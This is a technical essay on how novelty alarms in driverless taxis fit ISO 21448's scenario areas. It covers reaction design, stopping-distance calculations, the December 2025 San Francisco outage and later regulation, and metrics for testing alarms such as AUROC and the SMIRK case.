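The comparison with a blocked sensor does not hold for testing. Engineers know what a blocked sensor looks like and can cover a lens with ice or tape and check the result. For unfamiliar input, they can only test objects that somebody thought of. ISO's 2019 edition limits recognition of ODD exit in the same way, because it covers only "known unsupported" conditions.

The alarm also doesn't identify a triggering condition, such as a load at windscreen height. An image is unfamiliar only relative to a collection of other images. If the developer retrains the detector and the alarm on ten thousand pictures of projecting loads, the trunk becomes familiar although nothing in the street has changed.

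The relation can change even without new data. Henriksson and colleagues tested three detection methods from 2016 and 2017 on four image-recognition networks, at many stages of training. Even among versions of the networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the methods' ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar images varied by up to 10% on one set of unfamiliar images and up to 20% on another. Newer methods may be steadier, but the trunk could still be classed as "unfamiliar" in one software release and not in the next, and the developer would see no sign of this in the detector's accuracy figures.

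Then there is harmless novelty. Suppose that a fleet's alarms fire 1,000 times in a month and three of the scenarios would have led to a collision. Calling all 1,000 known hazardous scenarios would be wrong 997 times, and the alarm doesn't show which three are the real ones. Some of the others may not even be novel. To catch 95% of one set of unfamiliar photographs, the methods that Henriksson and colleagues tested had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones. (Some kinds of object appeared in both sets, which made this a hard test.)

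The alarm may also stay silent when the scenario is hazardous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing. It may not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or may not recognise a person at all. Koopman and Widen argue that learned systems have a basic difficulty noticing safety-relevant features that their training never captured. A novelty score that relies on the same network's features can have the same blind spot.

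Koopman and Widen also describe a robotaxi that crashed into the back half of an articulated bus it was following. Its software had tracked the front half and ignored the back. This closely resembles the trailer and trunk cases, except that articulated buses are ordinary traffic in many cities, so there is little reason to expect a high novelty score. Even extreme novelty can go undetected. With one of the four networks that Henriksson and colleagues tested, all three methods tended to rate random noise as more familiar than ordinary photographs.

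The argument from the training data has a related weakness. A set of examples doesn't define its own boundary, so the boundary depends on the chosen score and threshold. A low score therefore doesn't show that the specification covers the scene. Delseny and colleagues themselves list detecting inputs outside a model's domain as an open challenge.

### A tested response to scenarios nobody has identified

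The two sides are partly talking about different things. "When the score stays above the threshold for three images in a row, the taxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared" is an ordinary requirement that engineers can verify under clause 10. They can trigger the alarm artificially and measure the braking, or put a sofa in the road and check the whole chain from camera to brakes. In this sense, the alarm and the taxi's reaction to it are known and tested.

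Nobody can verify that the alarm will fire in time for a tree trunk until somebody has thought of tree trunks. The developer can only estimate how often the alarm fires in time across the unknown hazardous scenarios as a group. This timely detection rate belongs under clause 11 with the rest of the evidence about Area 3.

ISO's 2019 text fits this division fairly well. Testing is supposed to cover whether decision algorithms can "handle both known and unknown situations", which implies that a vehicle can handle a situation that remains unknown. ISO also lists design measures, along with systematic analyses and dedicated experiments, among the ways to evaluate Area 3. A developer can therefore take credit for an alarm as a design measure against unknown scenarios without calling those scenarios known.

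Delseny and colleagues describe a similar set of nested domains. In the innermost one, a machine-learning component works as intended. In the next, the component still copes with somewhat different input. In the third, the component fails but other mechanisms stop the whole system from failing. Outside all of these, the system fails. The trunk lies in the third domain, where the alarm may prevent the taxi from failing. The scheme does not require anyone to have identified the input.

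Every known scenario is a class, but one way to distinguish "projecting load" from "unfamiliar input" is to check whether an engineer can decide if a recording belongs to the class without running the alarm. For "projecting load" or "heavy snow", the engineer can look at the recording or check a weather station. For "score above the threshold", the engineer has to run the alarm software. A class defined only by the safety device's output does not identify which hazards the device covers. If such classes counted as known scenarios, a developer could define one as "everything our safety measures deal with" and declare most of Area 3 known as soon as it installed them.

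### Leaving the ODD and meeting something new inside it

The argument for calling the scenario known relies on ISO 21448 already accepting recognition of an ODD exit as a safety measure. But leaving the ODD is a different event from encountering something novel, although a vehicle may stop in response to either.

ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for specifying an ODD, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle may really meet where it drives, and the current operational domain, which is the conditions around it at this moment. A check for ODD exit compares the current conditions with the ODD. If the ODD allows rain up to 10 millimetres an hour and a sensor measures 15, the vehicle has left the ODD. Engineers know both the condition and the limit, so they can write test scenarios inside the ODD, outside it and at its boundary, as ISO suggests.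 A novelty score has no equivalent boundary in road conditions where engineers could place a test.

Koopman and Widen make the same distinction when they contrast novel objects and events with foreseen conditions that arrive unexpectedly, such as a torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The developer knew about heavy rain and had decided not to support it, but there was no such decision about the tree trunk.

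*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) gives samples outside the training distribution as an example of ISO 21448's unknown unsafe area, and samples outside the operational design domain (ODD) as an example of its known unsafe area. This works as a rough guide, but a sample can be outside the training distribution and inside the ODD, or the reverse.

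| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A road sign that the detector mistakes for a vehicle | The tree trunk, or a waterfall painted on a trailer |
| Outside the ODD | Heavy rain that the test fleet recorded but the developer excluded | A sandstorm in a city that has never had one |

The misread road sign shows that an unknown hazardous scenario can lie within the training distribution. An ODD check would catch the rain and perhaps the sandstorm. A novelty alarm would probably catch the sandstorm and might catch the trunk, but neither method is likely to catch the misread sign. On the technical side, Mohseni and colleagues distinguish monitors that follow rules, such as a check for ODD exit, from those that try to predict when a network will be wrong. They also treat errors on familiar input separately from unfamiliar input.

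ISO 34503 leaves some room for the opposite view. In it, ISO accepts that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, and therefore calls for vehicles to carry out fallback manoeuvres when they leave the ODD. A developer might read this strictly and treat anything the definition doesn't expressly include as outside the ODD. Encountering the trunk would then be an ODD exit, which the novelty alarm would detect. Even so, the alarm would show only that something unlisted may be present, and the developer would still not know what to add to the list.

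A developer could go further and write "familiar input only" into the ODD, which would make every alarm an ODD exit by definition. But ISO calls for objective boundaries, and a city council deciding whether to allow the taxis cannot check a boundary that exists only as a score inside the software. The rule would also put a collision with anything unfamiliar outside the conditions for which the developer had claimed safety. Koopman and Widen object to this kind of limit, arguing that a driverless vehicle must be acceptably safe in whatever environment it encounters, even if that means recognising its own limits and responding to them.

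### Fewer unknown scenarios or less risk from them

If the alarm works, Area 3 gets smaller, but ISO's 2019 edition is ambiguous about how to measure its size. It suggests picturing the size of an area as the proportion of scenarios in it, yet it adds "the risk of the unknown" in brackets where it sets the goal of minimising Area 3. The two measures can give different results for the same alarm.

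Suppose Area 3 contains 1,000 types of scenario, all equally frequent and equally harmful, and the timely detection rate is 40%. If the alarm catches every type four times out of ten, depending on light, distance and speed, the risk falls by 40%, but the number of types in Area 3 stays at 1,000 because each can still lead to a collision. If the alarm always catches 400 types and never catches the other 600, both the risk and the number of types in Area 3 fall by 40%. Area 2 does not grow in either case, because no one has identified a scenario.

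The 400 types that the alarm always catches have moved to Area 4, like the trunk scenario after the lidar check. ISO's 2019 text describes safety measures as shrinking Areas 2 and 3 and enlarging Area 1. That description fits only if the developer knows which scenarios the measures deal with.

The developer usually can't tell which version is true, because that would require a list of the unknown types. The developer should therefore describe the alarm's effect as a reduction in risk and make no claim about the number of unknown scenarios.

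The difference between the versions still matters for safety because the alarm doesn't protect against 600 types in the second version. ISO's rule is that a good average doesn't excuse a hazard that always occurs, but developers can't apply the rule to those types until somebody finds them. A good timely detection rate is therefore no reason to stop searching.

An alarm is most attractive when searching for unknown scenarios works poorly. Koopman and Widen warn that the hazards on public roads may be heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a great many of them and each is very rare. They think the standard's assumption that a developer can identify and mitigate enough scenarios before release may then fail. In the earlier example, the fleet had found only 1% of the 14,000 very rare types after 10 million kilometres. An alarm with a timely detection rate of 40% would remove 40% of the risk from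 the remaining types without identifying any of them, provided that it works as well on the rarest types as on those in its tests, which is hard to check.

### A known hazard that stays in the car

A scenario can still be hazardous after it leaves Area 3. The moving beverage can in ISO's emergency-brake example stays in Area 2, and the developer accepts it because it is very improbable.

Knowing about the can lets the developer reduce and measure the risk. In the 2019 edition, ISO has the developer limit how long or how hard the system may brake, to give a driver behind a better chance of avoiding a collision, and test the known triggers again in each new project. ISO gives no figure for how improbable a moving can is, but a developer could estimate one by looking for moving cans in recordings. Engineers can also roll a can across a test track and measure how hard the car brakes. Acceptance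 is not necessarily final. In its worked example of targets for false braking, ISO notes that if false braking happens once the system is on the market, the developer has to judge separately whether to act, even if the system meets its target.

The trunk with a working alarm is the reverse case. The taxi may stop for it every time, which would make it less dangerous than the can, but nobody can count trunks, stage the encounter or argue that it is rare. The developer can therefore argue that a specific known scenario is rare enough to accept, but for unknown scenarios it can argue only that their total risk is acceptable, using statistical evidence.

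### How each outcome changes the area

The alarm can change how the vehicle behaves in a scenario, but a person has to identify the scenario, and a recording only makes that possible. Henriksson and colleagues likewise attribute the move from Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) to Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) to hazard identification.

In the table, "hazardous", "harmless" and the area before all describe the taxi without the alarm. "Logged" means the taxi saved the recording and sent it to the developer.

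| Alarm | Scenario | Logged | Area before | Area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in time | Hazardous | No | 3 | 4 if the reaction always works; otherwise 3, with less risk |
| Fires in time | Hazardous | Yes | 3 | The same until an engineer identifies it; then 1 if the reaction always works, otherwise 2 |
| Fires too late | Hazardous | No | 3 | 3 |
| Fires too late | Hazardous | Yes | 3 | 3 until an engineer identifies it, then 2 |
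| Silent | Hazardous | No | 3 | 3 |
| Silent | Hazardous | Yes, for another reason | 3 | 3 until an engineer identifies it, then 2 |
| Fires | Harmless | No | 4 | 4, or 3 if the reaction creates a hazard |
| Fires | Harmless | Yes | 4 | The same until an engineer identifies it; then 1, or 2 if the reaction creates a hazard |
| Silent | Harmless | No | 4 | 4 |
| Silent | Harmless | Yes, in a random sample | 4 | 4 until an engineer identifies it, then 1 |

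The alarm can make a harmless scenario hazardous, possibly without anyone knowing. For example, if it makes the taxi brake hard for a painted waterfall, the car behind might hit the taxi. Choosing a reaction that avoids this is a separate problem.

The tree trunk can fall into several of these rows. On a clear day the alarm fires at 30 metres and the taxi stops, but the company learns nothing from the event if the taxi doesn't save a record of it. At dusk a week later, another taxi's alarm fires only 15 metres from a similar trunk, and the taxi is still doing about 21 km/h when it reaches it. The first stop was therefore no evidence that the scenario had left Area 3. The developer would have needed to know that the alarm fires early enough in every light and at every permitted speed.

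Suppose that the first taxi did send its recording. The scenario stays in Area 3 while the file waits in a queue. Then an engineer opens the file, sees the trunk extending beyond the detector's box, and replays the approach with the alarm switched off. In the replay, the planned stopping point is under the trunk. The scenario is now known, and because the alarm doesn't always fire in time, it goes to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 once the developer has changed the detector or the planner so that the taxi stops short of such loads with or without an alarm.

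If the alarm stays silent and the taxi hits the trunk, the crash will probably make the taxi save a recording. The scenario reaches Area 2 this way too, but by then someone may have been hurt.

A recording of a trailer in the next lane can lead to the same discovery. An engineer who notices the short box and works out what would happen behind such a trailer has identified a hazardous scenario, perhaps before any taxi in the fleet encounters it. That scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, even though the alarm fired in a different, harmless scenario.

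## Choosing what the vehicle does after an alarm

The developer has to choose the taxi's reaction to a novelty alarm in advance, without knowing what will set it off. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) reviews research on devices that monitor learned perception and finds that most studies do not investigate what the system should do after the device raises a flag. This gap matters because some reactions come too late to help and others cause harm themselves.

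### The time condition

Sensing, confirming the alarm and reacting must all fit into the distance that remains before the hazard. Let *d* be the distance to the hazard when the first image that could raise the alarm arrives, *v* the taxi's speed, *t* the total delay before it brakes and *a* its braking rate. The taxi stops in time if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

The delay includes the time the camera and the network need to produce a score, and the software may also wait for several high scores in a row. At ten images a second, waiting for five high scores adds 0.4 seconds after the first. The brakes also need time to build up force. In its 2019 emergency-braking example, ISO lets the braking rate rise by 15 m/s² every second. At that pace the taxi needs 0.2 seconds to reach 3 m/s², which adds about as much distance as 0.1 seconds without any braking.

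Suppose the taxi is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the end of the trunk is 45 metres away. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 32.2 metres, however good the alarm is. A total delay of 0.5 seconds adds 6.9 metres, so the taxi needs about 39 metres and stops six metres short of the trunk. A delay of 1.0 seconds adds 13.9 metres, so the taxi needs about 46 metres and hits the trunk at roughly 9 km/h. The longest delay that avoids a collision is just over 0.9 seconds.

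The result depends heavily on speed, because a faster taxi travels farther during the delay and also needs much more distance to brake.

| Speed | Braking distance at 3 m/s² | Longest delay that works with 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11.6 m | 4.0 s |
| 40 km/h | 20.6 m | 2.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 32.2 m | 0.9 s |
| 60 km/h | 46.3 m | None |

An alarm that takes two seconds is adequate at 40 km/h but too slow at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h, even an instant alarm is too late unless the taxi brakes harder. A timely detection rate therefore means little unless the developer also states the taxi's speed and how it reacts to the alarm.

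### Reactions that keep the taxi driving

The mildest reaction is to save the recording and drive on. This takes no time during the encounter and cannot make the outcome worse than it would have been without an alarm, but it does not help the passengers during it. Logging alone is enough only if the unfamiliar thing is harmless or the rest of the system can cope with it, which was the case for the trailer in the next lane but not for the trailer ahead. Ferreira and colleagues describe storing recordings for later labelling and retraining as a common industry strategy, which can make the system safer in the long run.

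The next option is to discard the doubtful output and use a diverse channel, one that senses or computes differently. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network cannot return a correct answer for an object outside the categories it has learned, so the reaction should not depend on getting a better one. Removing haze from an image and running the detector again can help in fog, where engineers know the cause of the error, but it cannot help with the trunk if "tree trunk" is not among the detector's possible answers.

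A lidar check for any solid object avoids this problem, but only if the lidar can sense the hazard and does not fail for the same reason as the camera. If a lidar's rows of laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart, neighbouring rows are 31 centimetres apart at 45 metres, so a trunk 30 centimetres thick, seen end-on, could lie between them. Lidar also cannot show that a person at the roadside is a police officer signalling the taxi to stop.

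Switching channels may take only a fraction of a second, but the taxi still needs its ordinary braking distance. The switch makes matters worse if it discards correct output. For example, a taxi that ignores its camera because of a painted waterfall may miss a red traffic light. A safer design keeps the detector's boxes and adds any solid object that the lidar finds.

A second channel can also cancel a false alarm. ISO's 2019 edition describes a road painting of a running child, which some areas use to alert drivers and which a vision system can mistake for a real child. Radar, or an analysis of how the image moves, can prevent the false braking. However, a developer who lets the lidar cancel novelty alarms relies on it to detect every real hazard, because a lidar that missed the trunk would cancel a correct alarm.

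Slowing down requires fewer assumptions about the scenario. At a lower speed the taxi needs less distance to stop, collects more images of an object before reaching it, and hits it less hard if they collide. It can also start braking at the first high score and stop braking if the next scores are low. In the example with the 1.0-second delay, suppose sensing and computing take the first 0.2 seconds. During the other 0.8 seconds, while the software waits for confirmation, the taxi brakes gently at 1 m/s². It then brakes at 3 m/s² and needs about 42 metres in total, so it stops three metres short of the trunk. If the alarm is not confirmed, the taxi has lost only about 3 km/h.

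The taxi can also widen the gap. Its planner normally stops two metres behind the trailer. If a high score makes it stop eight metres behind any vehicle, it stops four metres short of the end of the trunk, even though the software has not detected the trunk. This assumes that the hazard is close to something the detector has found. At 50 km/h the taxi would have to start braking 36 metres from the trunk, which leaves about 0.6 seconds for the delay.

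Slowing increases the risk when the danger comes from behind, or when the taxi needs to get out of the way, for instance on a level crossing. A wide gap also encourages other drivers to cut in, which shortens it again.

A restriction on the function lasts longer than a single manoeuvre. The taxi may continue with a lower top speed, without unprotected turns, or only on certain streets. In a 2019 example from ISO, a car reduces its lane-keeping function when it cannot clearly detect the lane, so that it does not steer when it shouldn't. This reaction suits unfamiliar conditions that last, such as snow or roadworks, and that the restricted function can handle. It takes seconds or minutes to have much effect, which is too slow for the first trunk, although the developer could direct other taxis away from the street. A restriction can also be dangerous halfway through a manoeuvre, for example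 if it bans lane changes when the taxi's lane is about to end.

ISO's technical specification *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) includes an example design for adapting driving decisions to changes in the vehicle's capabilities. Regulators can also impose restrictions. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to stop driving on the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

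### Reactions that need a person

Handing over to the driver relies on someone being in the driving seat, paying attention and able to see the danger. A driver who looked up would probably recognise a tree trunk immediately. The 2019 edition of ISO 21448 lists handover among the possible measures, provided that the driver can control the transition and it adds no risk.

Handing over to the driver can take too long. At 50 km/h the car covers 45 metres in 3.2 seconds, so a driver who needs four seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake will hit the trunk. Ferreira and colleagues also consider handover hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. They describe research that tries to gain time by predicting when perception will perform badly and handing over early. This might work for gathering fog, but the car would have little advance notice of a trunk on a trailer.

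A driverless taxi can ask a remote operator for help instead. This works only if the connection is up, an operator is free and the cameras show the hazard. The taxi also has to be safe while it waits. Even a prompt answer may take longer than the second or so available in the trunk example, so the taxi should slow or stop before relying on remote help.

Asking for remote help makes the situation worse if the taxi waits in a dangerous place or never gets an answer. Both become more likely when many taxis need help at the same time.

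### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests during the outage created a backlog, which delayed some responses and added to congestion.

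Waymo reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. A car that has requested confirmation waits until an assistant answers, so cars stood at junctions for longer when the queue was longer.

At a City Hall hearing in March 2026, a San Francisco supervisor cited Waymo's own figure of 1,593 stoppages, according to the local news site The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing. But only about 800 vehicles were in the area, so this figure almost certainly counts stoppages, with some cars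 stopping more than once.

According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. There may have been other effects, as SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state commission that the city's records could not give a complete picture.

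City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold. In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor's text messages show he told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. The company paused the service at 6 p.m.

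Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or roughly one assistant for every 36 cars. That can be enough if cars need help independently of each other. For example, if one car in 100 needs help at any moment, the 70 assistants have about 25 cars to deal with. But if a power cut affects 800 cars and 15% of them need help at once, that area alone produces 120 requests. The percentages are invented, but they show why staffing for average demand can fail when many requests have the same cause.

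Robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that operators may need to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. This may be difficult if the remote service handles each car independently.

The power cut did not test novelty alarms, because dark traffic lights were a known condition with a specified response. However, novelty alarms could overload the remote service in the same way. The first snow in years, wildfire smoke or a new kind of road sign could raise the novelty scores of every taxi in a city within minutes. A developer should therefore test the remote service with a large part of the fleet requesting help at once. Each taxi also needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer, and a next step it can take without one.

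Experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, argued in the CBS News report that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed the rules requiring one. CBS News attributed the problem partly to lost mobile service, while Waymo emphasised the backlog. For a novelty alarm, the vehicle's ability to reach safety on its own should come first, because extra assistants cannot help a taxi that has lost its connection.

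Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces requests triggered by a cause that engineers know about, but a developer cannot prepare a similar update for an unknown scenario.

### Rules for remote assistance and blocked roads

Infobae's *California permitirá multas de hasta USD 250.000 a empresas de vehículos autónomos* (2026) describes regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles published in April 2026. The rules focus on how quickly companies respond when their vehicles get in the way. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an order, authorise responders to remove their vehicles from an active emergency zone. Inspectors can impose fines of up to $250,000 for each serious violation.

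California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 in September 2026. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law sets rules on the location and licensing of remote drivers and requires local technicians who can attend incidents. Companies must also notify local governments of system-wide failures. Most of the requirements take effect in July 2028. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the state's new penalties apply after a vehicle has blocked responders for more than 30 minutes.

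These requirements attach heavier consequences to a badly placed stop, but developers still choose how the vehicle reacts. US performance standards for automated driving are still at an early stage. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first such standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, announced the project in July 2026.

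### Stopping in a minimal risk condition

Stopping in a minimal risk condition assumes that the taxi is safer stationary at that spot than moving. Braking to a stop from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds, plus the alarm delay. Stopping at the kerb usually takes longer, because the taxi has to find a free space and steer into it. It also requires more knowledge of the surroundings, which the taxi gets from the same perception that the alarm has put in doubt.

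A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a pull-over can cause harm. According to Koopman and Widen, another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software lost track of the pedestrian, and the vehicle pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Cyprus Mail reports that regulators then revoked Cruise's permit, which eventually led the company to cease operations.

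Koopman and Widen reject Cruise's attempt to present the event as an unforeseeable accident, arguing that a vehicle should not move before it has located a pedestrian it has just hit. An engineer could write that rule without foreseeing the exact chain of events. Their account involves no novelty alarm, but automatically pulling over after every alarm would create the same risk. After an impact, it is usually better for the vehicle to stay put until someone has checked around and under it.

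Staying put can harm people outside the vehicle, though. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, but they delayed responders and took up their attention. According to Legal 500, NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders".

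Water is another problem, because a vehicle that stops in a flooded street may have no easy way out. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo paused its service in November 2026 after several of its cars were unable to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

### Braking for nothing

A taxi that brakes for harmless alarms can cause a rear-end collision, the same hazard as in ISO's 2019 emergency-braking example. The system in that example can brake at up to 0.9 g (about 8.8 m/s²), and ISO's safety goal is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 0.34 seconds. Because the braking force in the example builds up gradually, the car would lose only about 3 km/h in that time.

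The taxi's stop from 50 km/h lasts more than 13 times as long as the 0.34-second limit. That limit comes from a system that brakes much harder, so it does not transfer directly to the taxi. The developer needs a similar analysis to set a limit for the taxi's own reaction.

ISO derives the risk from a simulation of two cars travelling at the same speed. The lead car brakes for no reason, and the driver behind brakes after a delay. The gap and the reaction time vary between runs according to known distributions. The output is the percentage of unwanted braking events that end in a collision, broken down by starting speed and difference in speed at impact.

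Braking strength matters to the traffic behind the taxi. Suppose a car is following at 50 km/h with a gap of ten metres, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds. If the taxi brakes at 3 m/s², the other driver must brake at about 4.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is possible on a dry road. If the taxi brakes at 0.9 g (about 8.8 m/s²), it has almost stopped and the gap has closed by the time the other driver starts to brake, so the car hits the taxi at more than 45 km/h.

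In the trunk example, braking harder, at 0.9 g, would let the taxi stop in time even after a delay of 2.4 seconds, but every false alarm would then cause an emergency stop. A better approach is to adjust the braking to what the taxi can measure, such as its own speed and the distance to the car behind, and to keep it below a fixed limit. In ISO's example, such a limit is part of the intended function. If a software fault allowed the taxi to exceed the limit, ISO 26262 would apply. The later risk calculation includes the overall harm from false alarms.

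### Arguing that a reaction is safe when the cause is unknown

The same reaction has to be reasonable whether the vehicle has encountered a tree trunk, a painted waterfall, a flood or a person under the vehicle. The developer can still argue that it is reasonable by examining it from several perspectives.

One way to choose the response is to assume that every alarm is false. Engineers analyse whether the taxi may brake, change lanes or stop for no reason on each type of road in its ODD. They can use ISO's two-car model and test-track runs. This should give them a braking limit and a list of places where the taxi must not stop, such as level crossings and fire station exits.

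The developer also has to assume that the alarm is right. Engineers can then list where a hazard might be in relation to the taxi.

| Where the hazard is | Gentle braking in the lane | Pulling over |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the taxi's path | Helps if it starts early enough | Helps only if the new path is clear |
| Beside the taxi | Usually does little harm | Can cause a collision |
| Behind the taxi | Can make a collision more likely | May help if there is time |
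| Under the taxi, after an impact | Helps by bringing the taxi to a stop | Can drag a person |
| In the road surface, such as deep water | Can leave the taxi stuck | Can lead into deeper water at the kerb |

Based on the table, gentle braking in the lane is a better first reaction than pulling over, which can cause new harm in more of the cases. In some cases, braking should also depend on certain conditions. For example, the taxi should check for a close vehicle behind before it brakes hard.

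The reaction should also not depend on the output that the alarm has put in doubt. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Its safety device can compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses, without identifying the obstacle. They warn that this is harder for vehicles that rely on cameras and learned perception, because even a simple backup controller may need machine learning to understand the surroundings. Braking in the lane requires less perception than pulling over, but a taxi in a bend still has to know where the lane goes.

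Finally, the argument must cover cases where the reaction fails. The kerb may be full, the remote operator may not answer, or hundreds of taxis may react at once. For each case, the developer needs a next step that the taxi can complete without outside help, and a plan for removing the taxi if it blocks the road. ISO's 2025 specification includes examples of how to organise a robotaxi service and what to tell first responders.

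The developer still cannot prove that the reaction is right for every unknown scenario. Braking may be the worst choice when a runaway lorry is coming from behind, and stopping may be deadly in a wildfire. The developer can reasonably argue that gentle braking is better than carrying on in most encounters, but must count any encounter that braking makes worse against the benefit of the alarm.

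## Testing how often the alarm catches hazardous scenarios

An alarm helps only in encounters where it fires early enough, so the developer has to test how often that happens. Most published tests measure something else, such as how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### What to count

The developer needs to measure the timely detection rate, the number of false alarms per kilometre and the share of correct detections that the alarm discards.

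The timely detection rate is a share of the encounters in which the vehicle would behave hazardously without the alarm. Counting images instead of encounters can mislead in either direction. At 50 km/h, the taxi covers the 45 metres to the tree trunk in 3.2 seconds, and its camera records 32 images. If the score passes the threshold only from the eleventh image on, the alarm flags 69% of the images, but it fires a second after the first image and the taxi hits the trunk. An alarm that flags only the third to seventh images flags 16% of the total, yet the taxi can stop in time if it keeps braking after the alarm fires.

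False alarms also need to be counted per kilometre driven. With the earlier threshold, which 0.1% of normal images exceed, a taxi driving at 40 km/h gets about 0.9 high-scoring images per kilometre. A rule that waits for five high scores in a row removes nearly all of them if they are scattered, but if they come in runs of six, each caused by one odd billboard or lorry, the alarm goes off about once every seven kilometres. The developer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate by driving with the complete alarm logic running. Three false alarms in 10,000 km, for example, would show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one per 1,290 km, using the same Poisson statistics as for validation distances.

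Lost correct detections matter when the system responds to an alarm by discarding perception output. If the software rejects a box around a real pedestrian because the pedestrian looks odd, the planner never receives that detection. An alarm that only slows the taxi loses no detections.

All of these figures change with the threshold, so they are meaningful only if the developer reports them together, for one threshold, one reaction and a stated range of speeds.

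### Why AUROC does not supply these figures

Researchers usually compare novelty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how well an alarm works at the single threshold a vehicle uses. In tests by Henriksson and colleagues, the same detection method on the same unfamiliar photographs had an AUROC of 87.8% with one network and 87.4% with another. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar photographs meant rejecting 63% of the familiar ones with the first network and 56% with the second. The network with the slightly higher AUROC had the higher false-alarm rate, and either rate would make the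 alarm useless on a road.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a software update halves every score, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold catches far fewer images.

AUROC also does not account for how rare the hazards are. Suppose the alarm fires on 1% of ordinary images and the fleet meets a projecting load once every 400,000 km. At 900 images per kilometre, the software flags about 3.6 million ordinary images for each load. AUROC would be the same if half the images showed a load.

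AUROC also gives an image taken five metres from the trunk the same weight as one taken at 45 metres. Close images are often easier because the trunk fills more of the picture, so they can raise the AUROC of an alarm that always fires too late. AUROC is still an easy way to discard poor methods early in development.

### The SMIRK safety case and what followed

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test that counted lost detections. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. A camera-based detector draws boxes around pedestrians, and a novelty detector then checks each box. The novelty detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It has learned only from development images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The software rejects a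 box when the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting big changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object changed the reconstruction error too little, so they switched to the contents of each bounding box. They also turned the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

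These are the results within 80 metres, on the data the developers used for their tests and the data a separate team used for verification.

| Data | Wrong boxes, without and with the novelty detector | Missed pedestrians, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test data, 105,588 images | 444 → 13 | 173 → 193 |
| Verification data, 158,066 images | 330 → 23 | 210 → 2,972 |

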